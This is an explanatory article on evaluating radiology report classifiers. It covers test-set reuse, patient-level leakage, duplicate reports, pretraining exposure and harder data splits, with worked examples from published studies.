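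The error in test scores depends on how developers use the scores. If they fix *k* models in advance and test them all once on *n* reports, the largest error among their scores grows only in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*), according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). If each new model can depend on earlier test scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k* / *n*), according to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021).

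In an extreme case, someone who has never read the 600 test reports submits 100 sets of random yes-or-no answers. The best set will score about 55% by luck. If the person then reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer for each report across all 100 sets, the result will score about 63%. It scores higher because it combines a little information about the test labels from each set's score, but it would still be right only half the time on new reports.

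Real developers don't behave like this, and the evidence suggests that they overfit less. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began much of the theory, cited examples from Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests, where entrants' scores often dropped between the reused public test set and a fresh one. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) later checked about a hundred Kaggle contests more systematically, using fresh test data from the same source, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021).

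Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily reused image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images rather than to overfitting. It also notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every competing model on the test set, a common practice.

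Two papers from 2019 offer explanations for the mild results. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* points to correlated errors, which limit the harm from reusing a test set, as they do with a validation set. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* argues that a test set with many classes is harder to overfit. The mild results may not carry over to radiology, where each finding usually has only two or three possible labels and test sets are small. One of the image collections that Recht and colleagues studied has 50,000 test images, so its sampling error is about nine times smaller than that of a set with 600 reports.

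Theorists have designed ways to reuse a test set safely. In the reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, a program keeps the test labels hidden and compares each model's training score with its test score. If the two are close, the program returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a set margin, it returns the test score plus random noise. Most results therefore reveal almost nothing about the test reports, and developers can test many more models before they overfit to the test set. The Ladder algorithm, which Dhar and colleagues list among the remedies for leaderboards, publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

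With only 600 reports, the noise would probably have to be about as large as the standard error, which would hide most differences that developers care about. A simpler remedy in *Dive into Deep Learning* is to keep several test sets and turn each into a validation set after use.

### The 687 chest X-ray reports

Report classifiers also have a heavily reused test set. It comes from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. Two radiologists labelled 687 of the reports for 14 categories, such as pneumonia and fracture. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) used these 687 reports to test twelve variants of a BERT-type classifier developed on reports from a different collection. The later variants apparently built on those that had scored best on the 687 reports. The best variant, CheXbert, had an F1 score of 0.798. CheXpert, an earlier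 program based on hand-written rules, scored 0.743, and a radiologist scored 0.805.

Picking the best of twelve variants can't explain CheXbert's 0.055 lead over CheXpert. The standard error of CheXbert's score is about 0.01, so even if all twelve variants had been equally good and their errors independent, selection would be expected to raise the best score by only about 0.017. However, the 0.007 difference between CheXbert and the radiologist is too small to support any ranking.

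Later teams tested on the same reports, knowing the earlier results. *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?* (Fytas, Breger and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare a new rule-based program and several generative models. Measured by an average F1 that gives common labels more weight, the rule-based program beat CheXpert by 3.4% on the 687 reused reports and by 5.0% on 650 new reports from Cambridge. The lead was larger on the new reports, whereas it should have shrunk if it had come from tuning to the reused set.

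A more direct problem, which Fytas and colleagues also found, is that the public version of CheXbert may have been trained on some of the 687 test reports. This version differs from the one in the original paper. Its developers fine-tuned it on hand-labelled MIMIC-CXR reports that they haven't identified, so users can't rule out an overlap.

Published scores on these reports are hard to compare. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (Abdullah and Kim, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.901 for a small fine-tuned generative model and 0.905 for CheXbert. The original CheXbert paper reported 0.798 for CheXbert on the same 687 reports, and both papers describe the metric in nearly the same way. A different version of CheXbert can't be the whole explanation, because the score of the rule-based CheXpert also rose, from 0.743 to 0.886. The scoring or the preparation of the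 reports must have changed. Comparing 0.901 with 0.798 would suggest a ten-point improvement, but Abdullah and Kim found no significant difference between their model and CheXbert (*P* = .35).

A ranking on the 687 reports may also depend on how the radiologists labelled them. In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small generative model on labels produced by CheXbert, then tested it and CheXbert on 685 of the reports. CheXbert scored 88.1 and the new model 84.2. The new model scored higher, 84.6 to 82.6, on 200 reports from another institution, the US National Institutes of Health.

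The labelling rules, rather than reuse or leakage, probably account for much of CheXbert's lost lead on those 200 reports, which were labelled under a different scheme. CheXbert was already behind (80.1 against 81.3) when Yu and colleagues tested it on 350 MIMIC-CXR reports labelled under that scheme.

### The CT-RATE labeller

Sometimes a classifier goes into wide use with a validation score but no test score, so there is no gap to interpret. One example is the classifier used to label CT-RATE, a public collection of 25,692 chest CT scans and their reports from a hospital in Istanbul. In *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 of the reports by hand for 18 abnormalities. They fine-tuned a BERT-type model on 800 of these and checked it on the other 200, and they describe no separate test set. They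 then used the model to label the remaining 24,692 reports.

A sample of 200 reports is small for checking 18 findings. A finding with 5% prevalence would appear in about ten of them, and a classifier that detected all ten would have a Wilson interval for sensitivity of 72% to 100%. If the team also used the 200 reports to choose a checkpoint, the scores would be somewhat too high.

Researchers have since used the labeller to score models that write reports from CT scans. They run it on a model's reports and compare the results with the CT-RATE labels. *RadAgent* (2026) describes the resulting F1 score as the most established metric in studies of CT-RATE. In *Enhancing Fine-Grained Spatial Grounding in 3D CT Report Generation via Discriminative Guidance* (2026), for example, Wang, Dai and colleagues reported raising the best F1 score on CT-RATE from 0.501 to 0.603. The labeller was trained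 on radiologists' reports, and its score on 200 such reports doesn't show how accurately it labels reports written by models.

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, compared CT-RATE's existing labels, nearly all of which came from the labeller, with radiologists' labels for 100 randomly chosen reports. The existing labels had an average F1 score of 93.8%, but they were much less reliable for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). For that finding, they agreed with the labels of a large language model, GPT-5.4, on only 79.4% of reports, and radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of the 99 disagreements they reviewed. Some of the reports labelled positive mentioned only small, unremarkable nodes. If the people who labelled the original 1,000 reports had also counted such nodes as positive, the 200 held-out reports could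 not have revealed the error.

*Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) reports that the labeller reaches an F1 score of 0.982 on the radiologists' own reports and concludes that it is "not a bottleneck". But the labeller produced most of the labels in that comparison, so the score mainly measures its agreement with itself rather than its accuracy.

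Reuse is also a problem with the scans used to score report-writing models. Hamamci and colleagues divided CT-RATE's patients into only a training set and a validation set, and other teams now publish their final results on the validation set. They don't all use the same version of it. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports results on a corrected list of 3,002 scan reconstructions, while some of the models it compares against were scored on an older list of 3,039 or on a single reconstruction for each of 1,564 examinations.

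## When does the test set repeat the training set?

Leakage occurs when information about the test reports or their labels reaches the model, or the people choosing it, before the test. Reusing a test set is one form of leakage. A random split can also cause leakage by putting one report in the training set and a copy of it, or another report on the same patient, in the test set.

A department's standard wording for a normal chest X-ray will keep appearing after the hospital installs the classifier, so it belongs in the test set even if it also appears in the training set. Repetition inflates the score only when the test reports resemble the training reports more closely than future reports will.

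### Several reports from one patient

In the invented example, 70% of the labelled reports went into the training set. If a patient has two reports and one is in the test set, the other has a 70% chance of being in the training set. If the patient has three reports, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.3², or 91%.

Reports on the same patient often share both wording and label. Suppose a training report labelled "fracture present" mentions a plate on the radius with one broken screw. A model that has linked the broken screw with that label will probably label the patient's next report correctly, whether or not it can recognise fractures in general.

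The largest measured effects of this overlap come from images. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites work by Yağış and colleagues on brain MRI, in which putting slices of the same scans in both the training and test sets inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%. The effect on report classifiers is probably much smaller, because two reports on one patient usually differ more than neighbouring slices of one brain, which are nearly identical.

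Labels that belong to the patient rather than the report make the problem worse. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examined a dataset that pairs chest X-rays with hospital records. For each of the 6,074 patients with several X-rays, the eight labels were identical on every X-ray, even when the X-rays were years apart. A report classifier's labels could repeat across a patient's reports in the same way if they came from the patient's list of diagnoses.

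The remedy is to split by patient, so that all of a patient's reports go into the same set. *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I. based Medical Imaging Papers* (2022) asks reviewers to check for a patient-level split whenever a patient has more than one image. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) makes this split the default for clinical notes.

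Not every team can split reports by patient. *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy* acknowledges that its split may not have separated patients and that its scores may be inflated. If patient identifiers are available, developers can estimate the most that this overlap could have raised the scores. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, a study of primary care notes, split by note and found that only 18 of 998 patients had notes in both the training and test sets. Those patients supplied 18 of the 217 test notes (8.3%). If the classifier would have been right about 85% of those 18 notes anyway, remembering the patients could have raised its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

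Some of a hospital's future reports will come from patients in the training set, especially in the first months of use, but a random split of reports usually exaggerates their share. It also lets the model train on a patient's later reports and be tested on earlier ones, which can't happen in practice.

### An ultrasound study that tried both splits

Ülgen, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports*, compared a random split that kept the share of each class the same in each set with a split by patient. They fine-tuned a Turkish BERT model to sort 394 reports on lumps and swellings into normal, non-urgent and urgent. Each split had 315 training, 39 validation and 40 test reports.

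| Test | Correct | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random split | 37 / 40 | 92.5% | 80% to 97% | 0.91 |
| Split by patient | 36 / 40 | 90.0% | 77% to 96% | 0.87 |
| Reports from 2022 | 32 / 39 | 82.1% | 67% to 91% | 0.76 |

The results on the two splits differ by a single correct answer. The splits also had different test reports, so even that difference may not be due to patient overlap. A gap of 2.5 points would be just distinguishable from zero with roughly 1,000 test reports in each split. Macro F1 was lower with the patient split for four of the five models that Ülgen and colleagues tried, but the models shared the same small test sets, so this adds little evidence.

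A test set of 40 reports is enough to show that the classifier clearly beats always answering "non-urgent", which would be right about 63% of the time. But the random split's test set contained only seven urgent reports. The classifier found all seven, but with so few, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 65% to 100%.

The 39 additional reports date from 2022, the year before the training reports begin. Ülgen and colleagues call testing on them an external evaluation, but they came from the same hospital. The model found four of the six urgent reports among them. Its accuracy may have fallen, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure. If it did fall, patient overlap is one possible reason. Another is that the new labels came from a physician who had not labelled the training reports.

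### Copied text and oversampling

Doctors often paste text from earlier notes into new ones. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* cites a study by Wrenn and colleagues that found 54% redundancy in the progress notes of the same patient. Radiology reports probably contain less copied text, since *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found less of it in notes that document a single event, such as an operation. Splitting the data by patient keeps most copied text within either the training set or the test set.

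Hospital systems may also store several versions of one report. *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes* (2020) started with 414,438 CT reports. Deleting exact duplicates removed only 1,491, but deleting preliminary versions of finished reports removed another 81,105. A search for exact duplicates misses these preliminary versions because a senior radiologist usually changes a few words. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) tracked the changes to 78,625 reports in Basel and found an average of 6.4 changed words per CT report and 0.2 per X-ray report. The most frequently changed words included "right", "left" and "none", so two nearly identical versions can need different labels.

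Developers can create duplicates themselves. When a finding is rare, they may copy the positive reports, or have a language model paraphrase them, to give the classifier more examples. This is safe if they split the data first and then copy only the reports in the training set. If they instead start with five copies of each positive report and randomly assign 70% of the data to training, each copy in the test set has a 99% chance (1 − 0.3⁴) of having at least one of the other four in the training set, and the measured sensitivity mostly reflects how well the model remembers its training reports.

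Extra reports from the same patients need similar care. *SHIELD*, which classified 555 radiology reports by the need for an orthopaedic referral, had few high-risk cases, so it used reports from all of the high-risk patients' visits but only first-visit reports for the other two classes. It kept each patient in one set, which prevents leakage between a patient's visits. But because follow-up visits appear only in the high-risk class, the model could still learn that "compared with the previous scan" suggests high risk, and this would raise its score on a test set built the same way.

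### Standard wording that will recur

Chest X-ray reports repeat a lot of text, even between patients. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) extracted the most relevant section, usually the impression, from 75,029 MIMIC-CXR reports. Cleaning, which mostly meant deleting repeats, left 57,711. The sentence "No acute cardiopulmonary process." alone accounted for 7.9% of the texts.

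Findings sections repeat less often. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) found that 11.9% of 122,500 MIMIC-CXR training reports had a findings section that occurred more than once, word for word. Some of these identical findings had different impressions. If a classifier reads only the findings but its labels come from the whole report, identical texts may have different labels, and the classifier can't label them all correctly.

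Splitting by patient leaves standard wording in both the training and test sets, as it should. But easy reports can obscure weaker performance on the rest. Suppose 240 of the 600 test reports in the invented example are standard normal reports, and the classifier gets all of them right. Its accuracy is 95% on all 600 reports but 91.7% on the other 360, and its specificity is 95.6% on all 600 but 92% on the other 360. Sensitivity, PPV and F1 are the same for both groups because the 240 reports contain no positives and the classifier flagged none of them.

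The 95% test score is still the right estimate for a hospital that will run the classifier on every report, but it is too high for one that handles the standard reports with a simple rule and uses the classifier only on the rest. The estimate may also become wrong when the department rewrites its templates.

### The Essen billing-code study

The drop is much larger in the billing-code study by Arzideh and colleagues. They collected 499,601 reports on 124,497 privately insured patients at University Hospital Essen, along with the 1.8 million billing codes that staff had assigned. They split the data by patient, with 90% for training and 10% for testing, and fine-tuned five versions of a 4-billion-parameter model using five-fold cross-validation on the training part.

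On the 50,126 held-out reports, the five models averaged a micro-F1 of 87.8%. Micro-F1 is a single F1 score calculated from the correct predictions, false alarms and misses for all codes together, so common codes dominate it. Arzideh and colleagues chose it because routine examinations make up most of the billing staff's work.

A later comparison with larger models used 500 of the held-out reports, drawn after excluding those that consisted only of a standard normal-findings template. On these 500, an ensemble of the five models, which assigned a code if at least three predicted it, had a micro-F1 of 70.3%, down from 88.6% on the full test set. The drop is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the lower score is 67.3% to 73.3%, and patient overlap can't explain it because both scores come from the same patient-level split.

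Excluding templates probably explains part of the gap. Even a normal chest X-ray has codes to bill, so easy templates raise F1 here, unlike in the fracture example. But the individual models predicted exactly the right set of codes for 77.2% of the full test set, while the ensemble did so for 35.6% of the 500 reports. Even if the models coded every template perfectly, templates would have to make up about 65% of the held-out reports to explain that whole difference.

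Other things changed as well. Arzideh and colleagues anonymised the 500 reports before testing, which altered the text. The mix of scans probably changed too, and the ensemble's F1 on the 500 varied by scan type, from about 60% for CT to 100% for ultrasound. In 150 of the reports, most of the codes followed the hospital's own surcharge rules rather than anything in the text. The two ensemble scores also seem to be calculated differently, with the 88.6% averaged over reports and the 70.3% pooled over all codes. Scoring the templates and the remaining held-out reports separately, with unaltered text and the same formula, would isolate the effect of the templates.

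Arzideh and colleagues also made a cleaned set of 350 reports. They dropped the 150 surcharge-heavy reports and deleted 163 of 586 codes from the reference labels because those codes were purely administrative. GPT-5, with code definitions and two worked examples in its prompt, scored 89.5% on this set, up from 58.1% on the original 500 reports. The fine-tuned ensemble rose only to 74.2%, with a sensitivity of 86.8% but a PPV of 64.8%. It had learned from past bills to add surcharges, so some of the codes counted as false positives were probably ones the hospital had billed.

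GPT-5 therefore seems better at finding the codes that follow from the text, while the fine-tuned models had learned more of the hospital's own rules. For complete bills, the 500 reports are the more relevant test, though the billing codes contain errors. Even on those reports, the ranking depends on the score used, since the ensemble had the higher F1 but GPT-5 got the full set of codes right more often (40% of reports versus 35.6%).

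### Text seen in pretraining

A language model may have read the test reports during pretraining, usually without their labels. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, measured the effect of this on 25 general text-classification tasks. Dubey pretrained one copy of a model on the unlabelled test texts and another on the same number of different texts from the same source, then fine-tuned both on the same 50 or 100 labelled examples. The additional pretraining raised BERT's average accuracy by 3.5 to 6.2 points. Using the test texts instead of other texts changed average accuracy by less than half a point in either direction.

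This is reassuring, but the tasks were not clinical, and a radiology report often contains the label the classifier is meant to predict. If a model was pretrained on whole reports and the test gives it only the findings, it might have memorized the impression.

Developers of the largest models rarely list their training texts, so researchers have to look for signs that a model has memorised a report. *EarlyDx* (2026) tested this with 200 radiology reports from MIMIC, the wider set of records from the hospital that produced MIMIC-CXR. The researchers cut each report halfway through its findings, asked models to continue it, and compared the result with both the real text and an unrelated report. The share of ten-token sequences that matched the real text exactly was 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 3.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. None matched the unrelated report. The longest match was twelve tokens, short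 enough to be a stock phrase, so the test didn't establish that the models had memorised the reports. It can't rule out earlier exposure either, since a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

A model pretrained on MIMIC has been trained on that hospital's vocabulary and style, even if it has not memorised any reports. Its score on MIMIC-CXR is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform on reports from hospitals outside its training data, even if its labelled training reports all came from elsewhere. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), which tests language models as judges of errors in radiology reports, adds reports from Open-i, a separate chest X-ray collection, to address this concern. But Open-i is also public, so the models may have been trained on it too.

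The same question arises when a hospital pretrains on its own unlabelled reports, as the London team did. Developers can protect an internal test by leaving the test patients' reports out of pretraining. If they pretrain on unlabelled reports from a second hospital and then test there, the test is still external in the sense that no training labels came from that hospital. But the score estimates accuracy at a hospital that supplies reports for pretraining, which may be higher than at one that only installs the finished model. Imanov and colleagues ask developers to disclose any collection they use for both pretraining and testing. Testing on private reports written after pretraining ended avoids the problem.

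### How to audit a split

Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, measured overlap by counting the words in each text, leaving out very common ones, and using cosine similarity to find the closest training text for each test text. Cosine similarity is 0 when two texts share none of the counted words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. In a collection of sentences about proteins, a random split gave an average similarity of 0.97. Keeping all sentences from a source document on the same side of the split lowered the average to 0.67, and the F1 score of BioBERT, a BERT-type model for biomedical text, fell from 77.9 to 64.4.

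The measure left out "not", so it gave "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" a similarity of 1. It would do the same with "fracture" and "no fracture" in a radiology report. More sophisticated measures can also fail. Rabaey and colleagues used a clinical language model to merge similar findings, but even at a threshold of 0.9 it could confuse a new consolidation in the left lower lobe with one in the right. They had to add a list of pairs that the program must never merge.

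With those problems in mind, an audit of a report collection could go as follows:

1. Compare patient and examination numbers across the sets. Count the patients who appear on both sides and the test reports they supply. As *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* points out for images, nobody can do this without identifiers, but a search for duplicates is still possible.
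2. Search for exact repeats, ignoring dates, capitals and spacing.
3. Find the most similar training report for each test report, keeping words such as "no", "left" and "right" in the comparison. State the share of test reports above several thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. For *tbiExtractor*, a program that reads head CT reports, researchers treated 0.70 as a near-duplicate. Imanov and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, so that nobody can pick a flattering threshold.
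4. Read a sample of the matched pairs. If they come from the same patient or are accidental copies, split again by patient, remove the copies and retrain. Keep standard wording that will recur in use.
5. Score the test reports again in bands of similarity, with sensitivity and specificity shown separately.

For the invented example, the last step might give:

| Similarity to nearest training report | Reports | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
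|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 or more (standard normal reports) | 240 | 100% | no positives | 240 / 240 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 210 | 95.7% | 26 / 27 | 175 / 183 |
| Below 0.70 | 150 | 86.0% | 28 / 33 | 101 / 117 |

Overall accuracy is still 95%, but the classifier gets about one in seven reports wrong in the least familiar quarter. Its sensitivity on those reports is 85%, with a Wilson interval of 69% to 93%.

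A lower score on unfamiliar reports doesn't prove that the model relies on memory, because unusual reports may be harder for other reasons. The mix of positives and negatives can also distort the comparison. On one dataset that Elangovan and colleagues studied, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.5% as similarity to the training data rose, possibly because positive texts were more common among the similar ones.

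A more direct check is to train two models on equal numbers of reports, one using a random split and the other a split by patient, and score both on the same test reports. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* uses this design for eye images. Some of the test reports come from patients who have other reports in the first model's training set, and the rest come from patients who are in neither training set. If the first model outperforms the second only on patients from its own training set, its advantage comes from leakage.

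## Can a harder split of the same reports replace an outside test?

Splitting by patient and removing accidental copies stop a classifier from scoring well by memorizing reports. But the test reports still come from the same radiologists, templates and years as the training reports. Developers who can't get reports from another hospital can make the test harder by choosing which of their own reports to hold out. Such a split can show how well a classifier performs under a particular change, but it can't replace an external test, because one hospital's collection contains only that hospital's ways of writing.

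| Split | Reports held out for testing | Future change it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| By date | The most recent | Next year's reports |
| By radiologist | Everything that certain radiologists wrote | New staff |
| By site | Everything from one clinic or scanner | A new clinic or scanner in the same hospital group |
| By length | The longest | More complicated cases, or a move to fuller reporting |
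| By vocabulary | Those containing chosen words | New terminology |
| Adversarial | Those least like the rest | No particular change |

*Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* used 126,556 reports by 17 neuroradiologists and warns that differences in their reporting styles could plausibly harm a model's performance. A random split would put reports by all 17 in the training set, so the test would never include an unfamiliar style. Developers can instead hold out all the reports by one radiologist at a time. A low score may still have a cause other than unfamiliar style, since radiologists also differ in the scans they read. To check, developers can train a second model on the same number of reports, including some by the held-out radiologist, and score both models on that radiologist's remaining reports.

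Report length is a less obvious risk. Olthof and colleagues did not test its effect on their classifiers, but they cite research in which BERT did worse than simpler models on much longer clinical texts. A split by length can also show whether a model misses findings because the software cuts off the end of long reports.

### Do harder splits predict scores on new data?

Søgaard and colleagues compared several splits on seven language tasks, and for each task they also had new samples from similar sources or later dates. One split held out the longest sentences, about 10% of the total. For another, adversarial split, they represented each sentence as a point in space, picked a point at random and held out its nearest neighbours, so the test set came from one region and the training set from everywhere else. This approximates the split with the largest Wasserstein distance between the training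 and test sets, a measure of how far one set of points would have to move to match the other.

The table gives results for six of the tasks as error reductions, where 1 means the model made no errors and 0 means it did no better than a simple baseline.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
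| Recognising a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Sorting news by topic | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The seventh task, rating machine translations, used a different score. The random split was too optimistic on all seven tasks, the length split on five and the adversarial split on four. The adversarial split had the lowest mean squared error, 0.011 compared with 0.030 for the random split, but the task of detecting swapped words accounts for more than half of each figure. On the emoji task, the random split was too optimistic by only 0.034, while the adversarial split was too pessimistic by 0.131.

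Liu and Dorr (2024) seem to contradict this in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*. They studied morphological segmentation, which divides a word into its meaningful parts ("avocado" + "s"), in 19 languages. They first set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as a new sample, then split the rest into training and test words, either randomly or adversarially. When they drew the new sample at random, the best model under the random split had an F1 score of 0.80 on both the test words and the new sample, while a model under the adversarial split scored 0.76 on the test words and 0.79 on the new sample.

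The two studies used different kinds of new data. Liu and Dorr's new words came from the same list as the training words, so a random split should predict the score on a random sample of them. Søgaard and colleagues took their new samples from other sources or later dates. When Liu and Dorr repeated the experiment with new words chosen to be unlike the others, the random split overestimated F1 by an average of 0.15 and the adversarial split by 0.09, which agrees with the earlier result. A split therefore predicts well when its test set differs from its training set about as much as the new data will, but developers rarely know in advance how large that difference will be.

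The studies still disagree about which split ranks models more reliably. Søgaard and colleagues found that a random split can favour the wrong model. In Liu and Dorr's experiments, models ranked the same on the test words as on randomly drawn new words in 91.5% of cases after random splits and 90.3% after adversarial splits. That difference is small, and the best model led the next by about 0.12 on average, which made first place easy to predict. Liu and Dorr don't extend their conclusion to other tasks.

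In their experiment, even the adversarial split overestimated how well models would do on the unusual new words, probably because the most unusual words had already gone into the new sample and weren't available for the split. A hospital has the same problem, since it can't hold out phrases that none of its radiologists use. An adversarial split also makes the model worse by taking unusual examples out of training. On the unusual new words, the best model scored 0.65 after training on a random split and 0.59 after training on an adversarial one.

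### The splytters library

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a free software library with 31 ways of splitting a dataset. Each method uses embeddings, lists of numbers representing the texts. Some hold out whole clusters of similar texts, and others hold out isolated texts or those close to the boundary between two labels. One method first picks texts whose label is unusual among similar texts. In radiology, it might pick a report that looks like a standard normal one but mentions a fracture.

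On five text-classification datasets, the adversarial methods lowered balanced accuracy by up to 36.1 points compared with a random split. The largest drop was on a set of questions, using a method that links similar texts in a network and cuts the network where the links are weakest. The same method did not lower balanced accuracy on a set of film-review sentences, even though a program could tell the training sentences from the test sentences almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). The method had mainly separated short sentences from long ones, and the classifier was about equally accurate on both.

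How far a score drops also depends on the split's settings. Raising the number of clusters from 5 to 200 changed one method's drop by a median of 15.9 points across 12 datasets of text, images and audio, so a 15-point loss on an adversarial split means little unless the developers also publish the settings. Larson and Shah recommend reporting the random-split score alongside the adversarial one, because with 31 methods to choose from, it is easy to find one that makes a model look good or bad. Their experiments show that these splits can be harder than random ones, but not that scores on them predict accuracy on new data.

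### Withholding words from training

A program that relies on particular phrases can fail when the wording changes. The Mozzi Lab wrote 14 search patterns that captured every finding and follow-up recommendation in an initial set of radiology reports. On 10,916 further reports, which contained new ways of stating the same things, the patterns had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 82%. Withholding certain words from training is one way to measure how much more flexible fine-tuned models are.

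Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, tried a harder split with a classifier that checks whether a report's conclusion matches its findings. They had 30,633 PET/CT reports. Labelled errors are scarce, so they inserted their own, for example by changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "severe" in the conclusion. They then retrained a small BERT-type model three times, each time leaving out the inserted errors that used one pair of severity words.

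| Pair withheld | Sensitivity to errors with that pair | Sensitivity to other severity errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| mild / severe | 96.2% → 71.7% | about 91% → 78.9% |
| mild / intense | 96.3% → 80.1% | about 90% → 76.7% |
| faint / intense | 97.1% → 95.6% | about 92% → 91.9% |

The approximate figures follow from the model's 92.1% sensitivity to all 1,698 severity errors. When trained without mild/severe errors, the model missed more than a quarter of them in the test. But its sensitivity to other severity errors also fell by about 12 points, so unfamiliar wording explains only about half of the 24.5-point drop. Errors involving "mild" or "mildly" made up about 40% of the severity errors in training, so without them the model had much less practice detecting severity errors of any kind. When Warr and colleagues withheld mild/intense errors, sensitivity fell by similar amounts for the withheld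 errors and the others.

The model had therefore learned something general about contradictions in severity, but its performance also depended on whether particular substitutions had appeared in its training data. This dependence could not be seen in the original score of 96.2%, because the training and test errors used the same word pairs. The experiment is a weaker test than a real change of vocabulary, since "mild" and "severe" still appeared in the ordinary reports and only the errors that used them were missing. Each row also comes from a single retrained model, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

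Developers of a fracture classifier could run a similar test by removing every report that contains "buckle fracture" from the training set, then testing on those reports. They should also train a comparison model with the same number of other fracture reports removed instead. Otherwise they can't separate the effect of the missing phrase from that of having fewer positive examples.

### Splitting by date

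A split by date is the closest to actual use, because a classifier is always trained on past reports and applied to later ones. Hirakawa, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) split their reports this way in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Extracting Pretreatment Pancreatic Cancer*, which tested a Japanese BERT model that sorts CT reports into three groups. The training reports date from July 2018 to June 2021, the validation reports from the following year, and the test reports from July 2022 to March 2024.

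| | Validation (median of three runs) | Test (chosen model) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, no pancreatic cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Sensitivity, cancer already treated or diagnosed | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Sensitivity, untreated or suspected cancer | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 96.2% | 94.2% |

Accuracy was two points lower on the test set than on the validation set, but the two sets had different mixes of groups, so the drop doesn't show a decline over time. Hirakawa and colleagues put 126 reports from each group in the test set, whereas 63% of the validation reports came from the treated or diagnosed group, which the classifier classified most accurately. With the validation set's mix, test accuracy would have been about 95.2%, and the remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance.

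The result is encouraging for a classifier tested one to almost three years after the last of its training reports. It doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier lost over time, because the validation reports are also later than the training reports. A random test set from 2018 to 2021 would have provided a comparison. Hirakawa and colleagues also point out that a later test at the same hospital can't replace a test at another hospital.

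Other classifiers have fared worse, although time is seldom the only thing that changed. Lacson and colleagues, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, had used 1,000 reports from 2016 to train a model that found follow-up recommendations. In *Machine Learning Model Drift* (2022), they labelled another 1,385 reports from 2019 and 2020. The old model's sensitivity was 66%, compared with 80% for a new model trained on old and new reports, according to Murphy, in *Addressing 'model drift' to recover AI performance*. Some of that improvement may come from having more training reports rather than newer ones. The old model's decline is also hard to measure, because what appears to be the original study, described in AuntMinnie's *AI could help radiologists track follow-up advice*, had 150 test reports, and only about 19 of those would have contained a recommendation.

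The model that does best on an internal test may not do best on later reports. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Machine Learning Models in Identifying Follow-Up Recommendations*, compared 32 methods on reports from 2015 to 2021. A small neural network did best on the impressions, with an F1 score of 0.979. On reports from January 2024, GPT-4 with a written prompt did best, with 0.973. The later test had only 100 reports, all CT, and the 95% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 0.937 to 1. The change in the top model may therefore be due to chance or to the type of scan.

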